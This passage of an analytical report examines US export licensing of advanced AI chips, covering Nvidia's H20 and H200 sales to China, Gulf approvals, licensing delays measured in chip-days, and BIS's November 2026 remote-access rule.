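Exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to countries in three BIS groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile-technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargo). China is in all three, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are in D:4. Exporters also needed a license to send the chips anywhere else if the buyer was based in Macau or a D:5 country, so chips for a Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia needed a license, while chips for a Malaysian firm's did not. Exceptions set out in BIS (2024) let exporters ship some less powerful chips without a license, in some cases after notifying the bureau.

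The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on January 15, 2025, would have extended the license requirement to most of the world. Under the rule, BIS would have presumed approval until a country reached its allocation of chips, and refused applications after that, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Buyers in 18 allied countries would have had an exception. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in its regulations. The law firm Willkie (2026) wrote in January that exporters faced significant uncertainty about licensing because BIS had not formally repealed or replaced the rule.

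Sales of AI chips to most US allies needed no license in 2025, so the chip industry's 76-day average for allies does not apply to those sales.

### Nvidia's H20 for China

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits that BIS set in 2023, so it could sell the chip to China without a license. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that these sales now required a license. Nvidia later said it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

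On July 14, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted. BIS issued the first ones around August 8. By then the chips had been blocked for 121 days, 96 of them before the assurance. The remaining 25 days were well below BIS's 62-day average for 2025. When Reuters described Nvidia's orders as part of the licensing backlog on August 1, only 18 days had passed since the assurance. If Nvidia had filed some applications before July, the official processing times would be longer, but the policy of blocking the chips would still account for most of the wait.

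Few H20 sales followed the license approvals. Nvidia told investors on August 27 that some Chinese customers had licenses but that it had not shipped any H20s under them. US officials wanted 15% of the revenue but had not published a rule for collecting it, while Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended on October 26, and said that large orders never came. Supply was not the problem. Reuters had reported in July that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock.

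### Chips for the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia reached AI agreements with the United States during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The plan for the UAE reportedly allowed imports of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Both countries still needed licenses for individual sales.

Microsoft said it received licenses in September to ship chips to the UAE with the combined computing power of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. In November, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The sales covered tens of thousands of chips worth an estimated $1 billion, according to a letter from two senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). They objected to the approvals because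 of the two countries' human rights records and close ties to China.

About six months passed between the agreements and the November approvals. Without the filing dates, nobody outside the government can say how much of that time was spent on review. Part of it was spent on negotiation, because the Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. The wait may also have had little effect on how much computing power was available. Chips can't be used until there is a powered building to house them, and the first part of the large data center campus planned for Abu Dhabi was not due to open until 2026.

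### The H200 for China

The H200 is more powerful than the H20, and until December 2025 BIS presumed that it would deny any application to sell it to China. That month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The formal change came on January 15, 2026, with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS would now review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, under several conditions:

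- The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay orders from US customers or divert factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

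The new policy covered only exports from the United States. Nvidia has the H200 made in Taiwan, so the chips first had to enter the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff on them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Licensing data on individual companies is normally confidential, but Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released BIS's records of these applications on November 19, 2026. Applicants requested 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's announcement. The approvals covered 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), and BIS marked them "Approved, not shipped" in a summary dated May 11, 2026.

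| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

These figures, from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), account for 572,000 of the approved chips. Seven of the nine approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests that BIS was limiting how many each supplier could sell to each buyer. Nvidia had asked for far more, including 445,000 H200s for Tencent alone in an application dated December 19, 2025.

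BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested. The published totals don't separate the other 2.6 million into those it had denied and those still pending on May 11, so they don't show how much of the gap between requests and approvals was due to delay.

An Nvidia spokesperson defended the process, saying that it had "spanned more than half a year" and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). An application filed on December 19 and approved by May 11 would have taken at most 143 days, which is less than half a year. The company may have counted talks before it applied, or licenses that came later. Even 143 days would be more than twice BIS's average for 2025, so the review may have been slow by ordinary standards.

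The official average is also a poor measure of processing times for AI chips, because 21 approvals are too few to affect it much. If 21 of the roughly 30,500 applications that BIS closed in 2025 had taken 180 days each instead of 62, the average would have risen by less than a tenth of a day.

### Why the approved chips did not arrive

The records stop in May, so the label "Approved, not shipped" doesn't cover later shipments. On July 14, Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25.

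By then, the main obstacle was Chinese import approval. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training AI models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, the everyday running of models.

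US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026). If the chips reached Hong Kong lawfully, the US had already finished its part of the process.

The size of the stockpile is uncertain, however. AMD accounts for at least 300,000 of the approved chips, so Nvidia had approval for at most about 580,000 as of May 11. A stock of 600,000 H200s would have required later approvals, and Reuters reported in July that three more Chinese firms had been cleared. Nvidia's revenue is harder to reconcile with the estimate, because $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

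On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Some approvals normally go unused. BIS has said, in a statement quoted by VnExpress, that exporters do not fully use a substantial number of their licenses.

### What a delay costs in computing

One way to measure the computing time lost to delays is in chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip working for one day. If BIS holds up 10,000 chips for 120 days and nobody uses them in the meantime, the loss is 10,000 × 120 = 1.2 million chip-days.

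The buyer loses far more computing time from a denial than from a delay. If the chips would have been useful for four years (1,460 days) from the planned delivery date, they would have provided 14.6 million chip-days. The buyer loses about 8% of that total to the 120-day delay, but would lose all of it to a denial unless it found other chips. The world as a whole may lose nothing, because the seller can send the chips to someone else.

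| What happens to the 10,000 chips | Loss to the first buyer | Loss to the world |
|---|---|---|
| BIS holds them for 120 days, then approves | 1.2 million chip-days | 1.2 million chip-days |
| BIS denies the license at once and the seller finds another buyer immediately | 14.6 million | 0 |
| BIS holds them for 120 days, then denies, and the seller finds another buyer | 14.6 million | 1.2 million |
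| BIS denies the license and nobody ever uses the chips | 14.6 million | 14.6 million |

Sellers can reroute chips, as Nvidia did in the quarter that ended in July 2025, when it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. When demand exceeds supply, a seller can also send new chips to other customers while an application is pending, so the delay changes who gets chips first but doesn't leave any idle.

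The Hong Kong stockpile lost more chip time because those chips were already made and set aside. If 600,000 were idle, every day of delay lost 600,000 chip-days, so two days lost as much as the entire 120-day delay in the example.

### Who gains from delay?

Critics of tight controls argue that they hand the Chinese market to Chinese suppliers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A similar concern reportedly influenced the decision to allow H200 sales. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press account that White House officials had found that a Huawei system, CloudMatrix 384, performed as well as one built on Nvidia's best chips. The officials also expected Huawei to be able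 to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The committee was skeptical, noting that Huawei was linking ever-larger numbers of less capable chips.

Chinese buyers have kept seeking Nvidia chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's report on the stockpile. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow. Chinese suppliers did gain a protected market, but mainly because Beijing restricted imports. US delays may plausibly have encouraged those restrictions by making the supply of American chips look unreliable, but in the H20 and H200 cases, the effect of slow licensing can't be separated from that of the earlier outright bans.

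The opposing view is that slower review protects the US lead in AI. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a January 2026 House hearing warned that more access to American chips could greatly strengthen China's AI and military ambitions. The high server prices support part of this argument, since they suggest Chinese firms were short of computing power. But the shortage came from US export bans and Chinese import limits. A buyer still gets the same chips if BIS takes five months to approve a license instead of one.

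Review time protects the US lead only if officials use it to catch dangerous sales, and the House records raise doubts about whether they did. The committee said that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Several of Nvidia's applications listed intermediaries that Mast called suspected smuggling fronts, although it is unclear whether BIS approved any sales through them. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, account for 31% of the approved chips. Some of these buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, so the 31% figure overstates the share that reviewers knew was going to listed companies. BIS replied that several agencies take part in each decision and that it had also sent Congress information on denials.

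Chinese companies could also avoid the licensing process by renting chips abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese AI developer could therefore rent chips in a foreign-owned data center in Southeast Asia without either side needing a license for the rental.

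### How the November 2026 rule raises the stakes

BIS restricted these rentals on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that AI chips will go to a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The threshold is the computing power of roughly 760 H200s. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

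Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. At the 2025 average processing time of 62 days, a data center that applies after December 17 would miss the deadline. BIS says those without a license could face future export restrictions, so slow processing could now interrupt computing that is already running.

The rule also adds a license requirement for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Other buyers in these countries now have to wait for BIS to process a license. If a Malaysian company orders 10,000 chips and BIS takes 62 days, the company loses up to 620,000 chip-days, while an exempt US cloud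 company building in Malaysia loses none. Long reviews would give customers in these countries a reason to rent from American firms instead of building their own data centers, and could shift ownership of the chips even if the number in the region stayed the same.

The number of extra applications may not show how much extra work they bring. BIS expected its January rule on the H200 to bring only 100 more applications a year, about 0.3% of the number it closed in 2025. Companies used that rule to request 3.4 million chips within months. Under the November rule, reviewers will have to find out who owns a data center and who rents its computing power, which takes longer than checking a routine shipment of parts.
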